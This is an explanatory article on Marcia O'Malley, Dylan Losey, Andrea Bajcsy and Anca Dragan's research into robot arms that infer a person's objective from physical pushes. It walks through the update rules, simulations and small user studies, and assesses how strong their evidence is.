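# Marcia O'Malley's research on robots that learn what people want from physical corrections

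## O'Malley's work and the question of how a robot should respond to a push

Marcia K. O'Malley is a mechanical engineer at Rice University. She works on haptics, the engineering of touch and force, and on physical human-robot interaction, in which a person and a robot exert forces on each other, directly or through an object. Part of her work concerns how a robot working by itself should respond when a person sees it doing a task wrongly and pushes it. From 2017, O'Malley, her doctoral student Dylan Losey, and Andrea Bajcsy and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, treated such a push as information about what the person wants. Engineers had mostly treated it as a disturbance that the robot should absorb safely and then ignore.

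O'Malley took her doctorate at Vanderbilt University in 2001, according to the Hamlyn Symposium, a medical robotics meeting. She was directing Rice University's Mechatronics and Haptic Interfaces Laboratory in 2022, when Kurp reported in *Marcia O’Malley named AIMBE fellow* that she had been honoured for her work on rehabilitation robots, haptics and robotic surgery. In 2026 she also chairs the university's mechanical engineering department, according to Rice's *5 Rice researchers elected AAAS fellows*. Her laboratory builds exoskeletons that exercise the wrists and forearms of people recovering from a stroke or spinal cord injury. It also builds wearable devices that vibrate or stretch the skin so that someone with an artificial hand can feel an object starting to slip.

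Losey joined the laboratory in 2014 and spent May to August 2017 as a visiting scholar in Dragan's Berkeley laboratory, where Bajcsy was a doctoral student. Nash (2018), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, interviewed Bajcsy and Losey together about the method that came out of the visit. Bajcsy is the first author of the joint paper, followed by Losey, O'Malley and Dragan. Losey and O'Malley did related work on reshaping a robot's path at Rice, without other co-authors.

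O'Malley's public remarks are mostly about usefulness. In *Gentle nudges teach robots to better assist us* (2017), she told Rice's Mike Williams that robots had historically taken over dull jobs such as welding and painting. People already talk to machines in the kitchen, she said, so "why not also have machines we can physically collaborate with?" In Rice University's *Robotics expert O'Malley to showcase research on Capitol Hill* (2016), she argued for federal robotics funding on the strength of results with stroke patients. In Rice University's *Rice expert* (2021), she explained that rehabilitation robots can now detect how a patient means to move and adjust their help in every repetition. Her seminar abstract, *Promoting Patient Engagement in Upper Limb Robotic Rehabilitation Therapy* (2022), is about keeping patients actively involved. O'Malley does not discuss AI safety or value alignment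 in any of these remarks. When she told Williams that much of the laboratory's work is about making interactions safe, she was talking about people working alongside machines.

### Who is steering?

In shared control, a person and a robot both control the same task. In *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (2018), Losey, McDonald, Edoardo Battaglia of the University of Pisa, and O'Malley surveyed the cases where the two are physically coupled. They divided the design problem into intent detection (working out what the person is trying to do), arbitration (the rule that divides control), and feedback to the person.

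To detect intent, a designer must first decide what counts as intent. A hand-shaking robot may only need to detect whether the person is actively driving the motion. A leg exoskeleton may have to pick one of eight states related to sitting, standing and walking. Other designs use a continuous quantity, such as the force on a handle or the position the person wants to reach. The designer then has to choose a sensor. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a movement early, but the signal is noisy. A force sensor in a handle is much more reliable, but its reading arrives later and doesn't show how the body planned the movement.

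The robot must then interpret what its sensors measure, because that is often not the quantity it needs. The review describes two methods that start from force but interpret it differently. Ge and colleagues assumed that a person's arm behaves like a mass on a spring with a damper, and took the spring's resting point as the position the person wanted. Erden and Tomiyama added up the robot controller's force over time and shifted the robot's target position in proportion to the total. A robot could therefore interpret the same push as two different instructions, depending on how its designer modeled the person.

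For arbitration the review borrows a scheme from Jarrassé and colleagues, in which person and robot each try to keep down some mixture of error and effort. What changes from one division of roles to the next is the robot's side of the bargain:

- With separate subtasks ("co-activity"), each side looks after its own error and effort. The wearer of a powered leg decides whether to sit, stand or walk, and the leg carries out the motion.
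- A robot that serves the person (the review uses the field's older label, "master–slave") works to reduce the person's error and effort and puts no price on its own.
- A robot that teaches the person also reduces the person's error, but its own effort now counts as a cost, so it withdraws help as the person improves.
- Equal partners do the same task while each minds their own error and effort, like two people carrying a table. In practice one usually leads and the other follows, and they swap.

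Losey and colleagues add that in some sense the second arrangement should always be present, because for safety the person must keep final authority when the two conflict. They say this in one sentence, citing earlier work on safe contact between people and robots, and don't develop it into a general theory of who should defer to whom. They also point out that if the robot will do the whole task, the person has little reason to take part, which hardly matters in surgery but defeats the purpose of therapy.

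Feedback can reach the person through sight, sound or touch. In one set of experiments by O'Malley's group, participants used a haptic device to hold a fragile virtual object against a wall. When they could not see the object, vibration and skin-stretch cues let them recover from slips much more often than force feedback alone did. In training, guiding forces improve performance while the trainee is attached to the machine, but in several studies the skill did not carry over to unassisted practice.

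All three parts appear in Pehlivan and colleagues' 2016 work on the laboratory's own wrist exoskeleton, the RiceWrist-S. A patient tries to follow a moving target, and the robot should help as little as the task allows. To detect intent, the controller predicts the joints' positions from the motors' known torques and compares them with the positions the joint sensors measure. A Kalman filter, a standard way of merging a prediction with noisy measurements, uses the difference to estimate the patient's force, so the device needs no force sensor. Unlike an earlier method, the filter does not assume that a patient's force depends on the limb's position, which suits people whose abilities vary unpredictably. It was also faster and more accurate than the earlier method.

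Arbitration in this example means setting how much error to permit. After each trial, the controller stiffens if the patient strayed too far and loosens if the patient did well. A second rule lets a capable patient move ahead of the target. For feedback, the patient feels the corrective torque at the handle and sees the current and desired positions on a monitor.

A rehabilitation robot is assumed to have the right trajectory, so the patient's departures from it count as errors. Research on corrections reverses this assumption when a person pushes a household robot, treating the person's trajectory as right and the robot's as wrong. Both cases use very similar hardware and mathematics, but a controller built for rehabilitation will resist the forces a person uses to correct a robot.

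Research on shared control has grown considerably since the review. For their 2026 survey, *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, including Losey, counted 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 in three general robotics venues. Joysticks, keyboards and similar devices were the most common input, used in 54 papers. Haptic devices appeared in 44, and kinesthetic control, where the person moves the robot by hand, appeared in 30 and was becoming more common. Assistive robotics was the largest application. Language models had only begun to appear, in three papers. Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among the rest was 10. O'Malley and Losey's experiments, with 10 or 12 people, are typical for the field but still small.

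### The robot's objective, and two responses that leave it alone

In the 2018 review, Losey and colleagues also imagine a robot that learns the person's reward function from their interactions and replans accordingly. An example is the task that Losey and other students used at Berkeley. As Williams describes it, a robot arm carries a coffee cup across a desk, and the person wants the cup kept away from a computer keyboard and low enough not to break if it falls.

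Many trajectories, or sequences of positions, lead to the far side of the desk. To choose among them the robot needs an objective, a reward function that gives each trajectory a score. Here it is a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

The symbol ξ stands for a trajectory. Each φ is a feature, a measurable aspect of the trajectory such as its length, the height of the cup or the cup's tilt. Each θ is a weight that sets how much its feature counts.

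Suppose the straight path is 1.0 metre long, with 0.4 metres of it above the keyboard, and a detour that avoids the keyboard is 1.3 metres long. If the weight on length is −1 and the weight on distance travelled above the keyboard is 0, the straight path scores −1.0 and the detour −1.3, so the robot goes straight. If the keyboard weight is −1 instead, the straight path scores −1.4 and the robot takes the detour. The person knows the right weights, but the robot has to estimate them.

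Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective that would explain a person's behaviour. This is the reverse of planning, which computes a trajectory from an objective. The review's example is Dragan and Srinivasa's system for operating a robot arm remotely, which estimates the operator's goal from their movements and helps more as its confidence in that estimate grows.

A robot can also respond to a push without touching its weights at all. Impedance control, which Neville Hogan introduced in 1985, makes the robot behave as though a spring and a damper tied it to its plan:

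motor force = k(p − x) + b(ṗ − ẋ)

Here p is the planned position at this moment, x is the actual position, and the dotted letters are their velocities. The stiffness of the spring is k, and the strength of the damper is b. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons holds the cup about 10 centimetres off its path. When the person lets go, the spring pulls the cup back. This method is comfortable and safe, and Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe it as the most popular way to control robots in contact with people. But the plan p never changes, so someone who wants the cup to miss the keyboard has to hold it away for the whole crossing.

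Losey and O'Malley kept the spring and let the push bend the plan as well. Their method takes the next stretch of the planned trajectory, represents it as a row of waypoints, and replaces it with a deformed version:

γ̃ = γ + μδHf

In this formula, γ is the planned stretch, γ̃ is the new one, f is the force the person is applying now, and δ is the time between waypoints. H is a fixed list of numbers, one for each waypoint, that gives the shape of the bend, and μ sets how far the plan moves for a given push.

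The shape H comes from an optimisation. Write V for the change to the plan, F for the forces the robot expects along the stretch, and R for a matrix that measures jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The method picks the V that minimises

−VᵀF + (1/2α)VᵀRV

The first term favours moving the waypoints the way the person is pushing. The second penalises jerky changes and is meant to make the robot's motion feel natural, because human reaching movements keep jerk low. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The future forces in F are unknown, so the robot assumes that the present push will continue unchanged. Chipalkatty and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that this crude guess worked better than more elaborate ones.

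Without further constraints, the solution would be V = αR⁻¹F, where the inverse of the jerk matrix spreads a single push smoothly along the path. Losey and O'Malley also fix the first two and last two waypoints, so that position and velocity match where the new stretch joins the old plan and the person feels no sudden jump in force. They rescale the resulting smooth hump so that its size does not depend on how finely they divide the path.

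The robot repeats this at every waypoint, so the bend builds up for as long as the push lasts. With μ at 0.05 metres per newton-second, a push of 5 newtons for 0.2 seconds moves the plan by roughly 5 centimetres, ignoring how far the robot travels during the push. The person has more influence over the path when μ is large, and the robot keeps control when it is near zero, which makes μ an arbitration rule in the review's sense. After a short push, the cup now goes round the keyboard and rejoins the original path at the end of the stretch, but the robot's objective still contains nothing about keyboards. Losey and O'Malley state that the person supplies only a direction of improvement and that the method does not try to learn the function being improved.

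They tested it on the OpenWrist, another of the laboratory's exoskeletons. Ten students steered an on-screen cursor around obstacles to a blue dot, first with impedance control alone and then with deformation added. According to Williams, deformation made the trials physically easier and significantly reduced the amount of interaction. The method could not change how long the task took, because it treats the timing of the original plan as correct.

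### Changing the whole trajectory at once

In a later method, a push can change the robot's plan beyond the next stretch of path. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, describe the whole planned trajectory with a few adjustable numbers, which may include the goal. They assume that the person pushes in proportion to the error between the planned trajectory and the correct one. Each push then adjusts the numbers in the direction that would reduce that error, and a standard optimal controller tracks the updated plan.

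In their first simulation, a robot stirs in a circle, and the numbers include the circle's centre and radius. If the person pushes outward all the way round, the radius grows, and if they keep pushing to the left, the centre moves left. Updates are fast because the robot alters its trajectory directly instead of estimating an objective and planning again from it. An update took 0.022 milliseconds, compared with 86.3 milliseconds for replanning.

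Twelve people at Rice then tried three kinds of robot on the OpenWrist. One let the person take over and learned nothing, one deformed its path locally, and one used the new method. When the path was wrong, by a little or a lot, the new method significantly reduced both the sum of tracking error and robot effort and the time people spent pushing, compared with the other two. When asked whether the robot had learned their trajectory, participants gave the new method an average of 6.0 out of 7, against 3.0 for the robot that only yielded and 2.0 for local deformation. When the path was right but the timing was wrong, the new method did no better than yielding on the sum of error and effort, and people complained that speed was hard to correct.

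These results are weaker evidence about preferences than they might seem, because the experimenters displayed the correct trajectory on a screen and everyone pushed towards that same target. The study tests whether noisy pushes can convey a trajectory to a robot, but not whether people know what they want or can express it by pushing.

One of the simulations shows a more serious weakness. The robot could adjust its distance from a stove, but its description of the task did not include distance from the person's body. When the simulated person pushed it away from their body, the robot treated the push as a correction to its distance from the stove. The new method still beat the non-learning robot when the missing feature mattered a little, but did worse when it mattered a lot. Losey and O'Malley therefore recommend a controller that does not learn when the designer knows little about which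 features matter. They also concede that for tasks with only two or three features, robots could already learn an objective and replan during the task, and that skipping the objective may not save enough time to be worthwhile.

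## How a push changes the robot's objective

Two years before they made that concession, Losey and O'Malley had helped build a robot that does learn an objective and replan during the task. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) reason that a robot plans the best trajectory it can find under its objective, so if a person has to push it off that trajectory, the objective is probably wrong. The same four researchers gave a fuller derivation and added simulations in a journal article, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021).

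### The person's weights as a hidden part of the state

In their running example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table. It carries the mug too high, and someone sitting nearby pushes it down. Bajcsy and colleagues write the reward at each moment as

r = θ · φ − λ‖u_h‖²

The first part of the reward is the weighted sum of features described earlier. The second part penalizes the force the person applies, u_h, so the robot cannot score well by leaving the steering to the person.

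If the robot knew θ, its problem would be a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning when the whole state is observable. Because only the person knows θ, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. The robot can measure the position and velocity of its arm, but it has to infer θ from observations. The value of θ stays fixed during a task, but it may differ between people and from day to day for the same person.

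The robot's observations are the person's forces. To learn from them it needs an observation model, a rule that gives the probability of each possible push under each possible θ:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)

Here x is the state of the arm and u_r is the robot's motor command. Q is the total reward that would follow if the push and the command acted together now and the robot behaved perfectly from then on. If one push has a Q of 2 and another has a Q of 1, the model makes the first push e times as likely as the second, or about 2.7 times. The model therefore treats the person as approximately rational, usually but not always pushing in a direction that helps. Losey and colleagues add that the older view, which treats pushes as random disturbances, fits the same framework. It amounts to choosing a uniform distribution, where every push is equally likely whatever the person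 wants, so the robot can learn nothing from any of them.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions that research on corrections has relied on, including that people correct a robot only when its objective differs significantly from theirs, and that they can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary. Someone who grabs the arm out of nervousness when it was about to lower the mug anyway violates both assumptions.

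### Three approximations that make it fast enough

Solving the POMDP would give the best possible response to every push. The robot would even account for future pushes when planning, because the person's force moves the arm and reduces the reward. Bajcsy and colleagues wrote down the POMDP to make clear what the best response would be, and did not intend to solve it.

This is difficult because the robot would have to plan for every belief it might come to hold about θ, where a belief is a probability distribution over the weights. For an arm with seven joints, the state has 14 dimensions for positions and velocities, plus one for each feature, all continuous. Losey and colleagues cite a toy problem with a four-dimensional state that recent solvers could not solve exactly within a second. The robot has to respond to a push within milliseconds, or a second at most.

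The researchers first separate learning from control. The robot plans as though it will find out θ at the next moment, a known shortcut called QMDP. After each push, it updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, then separately chooses the action with the highest average Q over that belief. The drawback is that the robot never acts to gain information, such as by lowering the mug slightly to see whether the person relaxes. It also plans as though nobody will touch it, which the researchers consider an advantage because a robot should not rely on people to move it.

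The robot then drops the belief and keeps only θ̂, the most probable value of θ. It no longer has to track a distribution over several continuous weights, but a single estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

Even with one value of θ, computing Q takes too long, so the last step is to compare whole trajectories instead of single actions. For control, the robot finds the trajectory that scores best under θ̂ and follows it with impedance control, so the arm still yields to the hand. For learning, it converts the push into an intended trajectory, the path it infers the person wanted, using a version of Losey and O'Malley's deformation formula. Here the robot uses the bent path only as evidence, not as its new plan, and the observation model becomes

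P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

where ξ_r is the planned trajectory and ξ_h the intended one. In other words, people tend to want trajectories that score well under their own weights and that do not depart from the robot's plan more than necessary. To evaluate this, the robot only has to add up features along paths.

### From a push to a new weight

To turn this into an actual probability, the robot needs the constant of proportionality, which is an integral over every trajectory the person could have intended. Bajcsy and colleagues estimate it with Laplace's method, which replaces the curve under the integral with a bell curve, here built around the robot's current plan. The probability is then roughly

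exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

This estimate should be most accurate when the robot's plan is nearly right, because that plan is the best trajectory only under the current weights.

They also give the robot a bell-shaped prior with variance α around its starting weights θ̂⁰, so that a large change needs more evidence than a small one. If the pushes are independent of each other, the most probable θ is the one that maximises

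Σ [R(ξ_h; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ)] − (1/2α)‖θ − θ̂⁰‖²

where the sum runs over the pushes so far. The effort term has dropped out because it does not contain θ. R is a weighted sum of features, so setting the derivative to zero gives a very short answer:

new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Φ is the total of each feature along a trajectory. If the intended trajectory has more of some feature than the planned one, the robot increases that feature's weight. The constant α acts as a learning rate. According to the derivation, it should be larger when the designer is less certain about the starting weights, so that a single push changes them more.

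Suppose the weight on closeness to the table starts at 0, so the mug's height makes no difference to the plan. The planned trajectory has a closeness total of 0.3. The person pushes down, and the intended trajectory has a total of 0.7. With α at 0.5, the new weight is

0 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2

The robot replans with this weight, and the mug stays low for the rest of the task after the person lets go. If the push continues, the robot repeats the calculation at the next moment. For example, if the new plan has a total of 0.6 and the push would raise it to 0.7, the weight rises by only 0.05, to 0.25. Once the plan matches what the person wants, they have no reason to push and the weight stops changing.

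Changing a weight in the robot's objective also changes parts of the path where nobody pushed. In the researchers' illustration, a person pushes a robot away from the first of two obstacles, and the robot replans its path to stay farther from both. Deforming the path alone would have bent it only near the first obstacle.

The robot always replans from the original starting point, even when it is halfway through the task. Planning from the arm's current position would save computing time, but each new plan would begin wherever the person had just pushed the arm. The virtual spring would then never stretch, and the person would feel no resistance. Losey and colleagues want people to feel that resistance because it helps them judge what the robot is planning and whether it needs another push.

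When nobody pushes, the intended and planned trajectories are identical and the weights do not change. This loses information that the full model uses, since a person who watches the robot and leaves it alone also provides evidence that its objective is acceptable. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, try to use more of this context. They trained models on 876 corrections from 120 people, including the robot's behaviour before each intervention as well as the correction itself. Using both worked well for inferring the person's goal and for forecasting corrections.

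The update rule has the same form as one that Shivaswamy and Joachims had devised for coactive learning, in which a user repeatedly improves on what a system proposes. Jain and colleagues had already applied that earlier rule to robot arms. The two rules are identical if the intended trajectory is the plan with one waypoint moved. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich's maximum margin planning, with its loss function removed, also gives the same update if the robot treats the intended trajectory as a new demonstration. Bajcsy and colleagues' contribution was to derive the rule from the hidden-objective problem and use it during the task, whereas the earlier methods improve the robot's next attempt. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) groups their method with later ones in which people give feedback by moving the robot, and adds the option of moving things in the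 scene instead.

### What the simulations compared

To see how much the approximations degraded performance, Losey and colleagues simulated a robot as a point carrying a cup across a plane. Its initial objective counted only path length, so it planned a straight line. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and guided the robot back whenever it strayed too far from the desired path. One robot used the update rule, another kept a full belief about θ and followed the QMDP solution, computed offline, and a third used impedance control and did not learn. To make the QMDP solution computable, the researchers limited the unknown weight to 0 or 1 and gave the correct value, 1, a starting probability of 10 per cent.

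The QMDP robot learned faster and had the lowest regret, meaning the reward lost by acting on the estimated objective instead of the true one. Both learning robots had much less regret than the one using impedance control. The simulated person in this test did not push the way the observation model assumes, so the researchers also simulated one who did. Normalized regret was then 0.62 with the update rule and 0.55 with QMDP, a difference they call negligible compared to impedance control.

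The researchers call the offline solution the gold standard, which is a bit generous because QMDP already separates learning from control. The comparison therefore measures what the robot loses by keeping a single estimate and by comparing trajectories, but not what it loses by never seeking information. With only one unknown weight and two possible values for it, the robot had little information to seek.

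The other comparison was with deformation alone. This time the simulated person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop, and both robots bent their paths by the same formula. One adopted the bent path as its plan, and the other used it to update its weights and replan. The deforming robot's path improved piece by piece, and the researchers show it still changing up to the seventh correction. The learning robot was avoiding the laptop after four corrections and then followed the desired path by itself. Learning needed fewer corrections and less effort from the person. (One sentence in the article gives the effort result the wrong way round. The figure's caption and the article's conclusion both have deformation costing more effort, as does Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a doctoral dissertation that reuses the figure.)

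### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues then tested the method on a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. They recruited ten people from the Berkeley community, five men and five women aged 18 to 34. All had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. Each person worked with a robot that learned from pushes and with one that used impedance control alone, and the researchers varied which came first.

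After a practice task, participants corrected the arm in three tasks. The arm tilted the cup and risked a spill in the first, carried the cup too high above the table in the second, and moved it over a laptop in the third. A full run lasted 15 seconds, and everyone tried each task twice with each robot. The researchers chose the correct objective themselves because they could not know each person's private preferences. They showed participants the robot's original trajectory and the desired one, and told them to change the first into the second with as little physical intervention as possible.

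Participants applied significantly less force to the learning robot (F(1,116) = 86.29) and spent less time in contact with it (F(1,116) = 75.52). Task cost, which measured only the error in the one feature that needed correcting, was also lower (F(1,116) = 21.85). All three p-values were below 0.0001. The F statistic compares the difference between the two robots with the leftover variation in the measurements, so a large value is strong evidence of a difference, which may still be small.

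Ten people doing three tasks twice with two robots produce 120 measurements, and subtracting one for each of the four averages estimated in the design gives the figure of 116. The analysis therefore seems to have counted repeated attempts by the same person as separate evidence, which makes the p-values a less reliable guide to how other people would do.

Participants also rated both robots on a seven-point scale, where a higher number is always better:

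| Aspect rated | Impedance control | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| It took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
| Its responses were easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Its responses were not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

The researchers had expected people to find the learning robot more predictable, but the last two rows show no sign that they did. One participant reported that after a hard enough push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. This fits the method, because the learning robot replans and can change parts of its path where the person was not pushing. Under impedance control, the robot acts like a spring and responds the same way every time. People also improved marginally on their second attempt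 with impedance control but not with the learning robot, which the researchers take as a hint that impedance control is easier to get used to.

The gap in understanding scores is less impressive than its size suggests, because one of the questions behind the score was whether the robot had learned from corrections, and the impedance robot was designed not to learn. The study shows that people can tell a robot that learns from one that doesn't, and that they prefer the one that learns. It does not show that learning an objective works better than the simpler method of deforming the path, since participants never tried a robot that did that. The evidence for that comparison comes from the simulation.

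The conditions also favoured the method. As in Losey and O'Malley's 2019 study, participants were conveying a preference the researchers had given them. The instruction to intervene as little as possible made them behave more like the effort-saving person in the model. In every task the robot's objective had just two features, path length and the one that was wrong, so the robot had to learn only one number and did not have to work out which feature a push was about. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that real objectives will have more features and that a push may give information about only some of them. They expect a robot would then need to gather information actively, an ability the robot lost when they separated learning from control.

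Like deformation, this method also could not learn preferences about timing. Losey and colleagues think learning them would require a different way of inferring the intended trajectory, and perhaps a return to the single actions they had abandoned for speed. The 2017 paper also leaves open when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task. Someone who pushes the mug down today may want it low every time, or may have been worried only about that particular mug.

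## What to learn from an imperfect correction

Most tasks involve more unknown weights than the single one in the ten-person study, and people rarely push a seven-joint arm precisely enough to change only one feature. Someone who pushes the mug down may also tilt it. Under the basic update rule, the robot then changes its weight on keeping the mug upright as well, even though the person had no complaint about the angle. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and the person has to undo it with more pushes.

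In 2018, O'Malley co-wrote two papers on imprecise corrections. In the first, with Bajcsy, Losey and Dragan, the robot learns from only part of each correction. In the second, with Losey, the robot tracks how uncertain it is about each weight and changes the uncertain ones most.

### One feature at a time

In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018) assume that at any moment the person is trying to change a single feature, so the robot has to work out which one.

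If the person is correcting feature i, the weight θᵢ must be wrong. Changing that weight would change the robot's best trajectory, which would shift the feature totals in some direction Jᵢ. A perfect correction would shift the totals in exactly that direction. Real corrections only come close, so the robot uses the observation model

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp |Jᵢ · ΔΦ|

where ΔΦ is the difference in feature totals between the intended trajectory and the planned one. The more closely this difference lines up with Jᵢ, the more probable it is that the person was correcting feature i. The absolute value is there because the person may want more of the feature or less of it.

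Computing Jᵢ during a push would take too long, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The most probable feature is then the one whose total changed most, and the robot applies the basic update to that feature's weight alone. They scale all the features to have the same sensitivity so that the comparison is fair.

Suppose a push meant to lower the mug raises the closeness-to-table total by 0.4 and cuts the upright total by 0.1. With α at 0.5, the basic rule raises the table weight by 0.2 and lowers the upright weight by 0.05. The one-at-a-time rule makes only the change to the table weight.

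The robot chooses again at every timestep, so a person can lower the mug first and straighten it later in the same task. But the rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had raised the table total by 0.1 and cut the upright total by 0.2, the robot would have lowered the upright weight by 0.1 and learned nothing about height. The basic rule would have made the same mistake about the angle but also learned something about height.

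Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation with three features: path length, closeness to the table and distance from the person. The weights on the table feature and distance from the person both started at 0, and the simulated person wanted them to be 0.5 and 0, respectively. When this person corrected the robot perfectly, the two rules produced the same behaviour.

The researchers then added random error to the pushes, with a bias towards the person's own body. The person now had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 timesteps under the basic rule and 3.56 under the one-at-a-time rule. Under the basic rule, the robot also learned from the early pushes to come closer to the person, who then struggled to undo this in the second half of the task.

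### Twelve people and two rules

Twelve members of the Berkeley community, 11 of them with technical backgrounds, then tried both rules on the JACO2 arm. In one task, only the table weight was wrong, so the arm carried a cup too high above the table. In the other, the table and cup weights were both wrong, so the arm carried the cup too high and at the wrong angle. As in the first study, the researchers chose the correct objective and showed participants the desired trajectory.

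The table shows how the one-at-a-time rule did compared with the basic rule:

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned trajectory | Better | Better |
| Height on the final learned trajectory | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
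| Force and interaction time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The clearest result is that the rule reduced updates in the wrong direction for both the cup weight (F(1,81) = 44.91, p < 0.0001) and the table weight (F(1,81) = 22.02, p < 0.0001). When both weights were wrong, the robot also learned a better objective. When only height was wrong, the rule protected the already correct cup weight, but the robot learned less accurately about height, which was the only thing people were trying to teach it.

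Losey and colleagues call the height result surprising. They suggest that the rule helps more when the teaching task is complex, but that is hard to judge from two tasks. The rule may also have discarded useful information, since the robot learns nothing about height whenever the push tilts the cup more than it lowers it.

The simulation had suggested that the rule would save people work, but in the study it didn't significantly reduce force or interaction time. The regret of the path the arm followed didn't differ significantly overall either. The rule mainly improved what the robot had learned by the end. That would be useful if the robot kept its weights for another task, but the researchers did not test this.

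Participants rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at updating what they meant to change (p = 0.031) and less likely to learn things they would have to undo (p < 0.01). Their ratings of whether they had taught the task successfully and of how easy mistakes were to undo did not differ significantly.

The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, but not how to teach it. People may have pushed more carefully when they knew that only the largest change would count. The paper's abstract, reprinted in CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), describes the method as letting the "human-robot team" concentrate on one feature, so part of the benefit may come from people teaching differently. But the study can't separate this effect from that of the robot ignoring part of each push, and knowing the rule could also have influenced the ratings.

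Losey and Bajcsy later helped test the rule against a newer method. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) add a correction term, computed by a neural network, to the basic rule. They train the network in advance on simulated people who push imprecisely, so that more of those pushes move the weights towards the right values. Twelve people at Virginia Tech then taught a robot arm three tasks with three or four features each. With the new method, they spent significantly less time correcting the robot than with the one-at-a-time method, and the robot's regret was significantly lower.

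Mehta and colleagues point out that learning one weight at a time slows learning overall. However, their method had an advantage because its training covered the objectives of two of the three tasks. They also didn't include the basic rule in the study with people, so the results don't show whether updating one weight is better than updating all of them.

### Learning most where the robot is least certain

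Under the one-at-a-time rule, the robot interprets each push on its own. Even after people have corrected it about a laptop twenty times, the next such push can change the weight it gives the laptop as much as the first did. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) have the robot track how certain it is about each weight.

In one example from this research, a robot carries coffee past a laptop, with a table nearby. The person pushes it away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the table. If the robot keeps only its best estimate of what the person wants, it will avoid both, even though the person might like it to cross the table. If it tracks its uncertainty, it can be confident about the laptop and still unsure about the table.

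To do this, Losey and O'Malley use a Kalman filter, the same tool that estimates a patient's force in the RiceWrist-S. Here it estimates the person's weights, which the robot cannot measure directly. They assume that the weights stay the same from one correction to the next except for a small random drift, which they include because people may not know exactly what they want. They also assume that the person is trying to show the robot the best trajectory under those weights, but that the feature totals of the corrected trajectory contain some random error.

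The resulting update looks almost the same as before:

new θ = old θ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The only difference is that a gain K replaces the fixed learning rate α. With one weight and no drift, the gain is

K = PH / (H²P + N)

P is the variance of the robot's estimate, so a large P means the robot is uncertain. N is the variance of the error in the person's corrections. H, the sensitivity, is how much the feature total of the best trajectory changes when the weight changes. After each correction, the variance falls to (1 − KH)P.

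Suppose H and N are both 1. If the variance is 1, the gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the variance falls to 0.5. The next two gains are 0.33 and 0.25, so the robot changes its estimate less as evidence builds up. If the variance starts at 0.01, the gain is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01, and the robot barely responds. Drift in the weights keeps the gain from falling to zero.

With several weights, P, H and K become matrices, and a correction can change some weights much more than others. Suppose the table weight has a variance of 1, the upright weight has a variance of 0.01, and the two don't interact. The push that raised the table total by 0.4 and cut the upright total by 0.1 then raises the table weight by 0.2 but lowers the upright weight by only 0.001. The accidental tilt has almost no effect, and the robot doesn't have to identify which feature the push was about.

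This only helps if the robot's confidence is justified. If the upright weight is wrong and its variance starts at 0.01, it would take 100 corrections to move the estimate halfway to the right value, even if every correction pointed exactly to that value. The filter can't detect the error from a surprising push, because its formula for the new variance doesn't include the correction itself. A push that contradicts the estimate therefore raises the robot's confidence as much as one that agrees with it.

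Losey and O'Malley describe corrections as improvements that need not be perfect, but their filter treats each one as an attempt at the best possible trajectory. Wang and Fitzgerald assume only that the person prefers the corrected behaviour to what the robot would otherwise have done.

### Choosing situations that draw useful corrections

Because the new variance does not depend on the correction, the robot can calculate, before anyone touches it, how much it would learn from a situation. Losey and O'Malley use this to let the robot choose its starting position, or the arrangement of objects in a virtual scene, so that the next correction leaves the least uncertainty.

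The robot learns most in situations with a high sensitivity H. If the laptop is far from the planned path, small corrections don't change the laptop feature, so the robot learns nothing about it. In the one-weight example, the variance stays at 1 when H is 0, falls to 0.5 when H is 1, and falls to 0.2 when H is 2.

The robot chose to start between the laptop and the table when it was equally unsure about both, and closer to the table when Losey and O'Malley made it less certain about the table.

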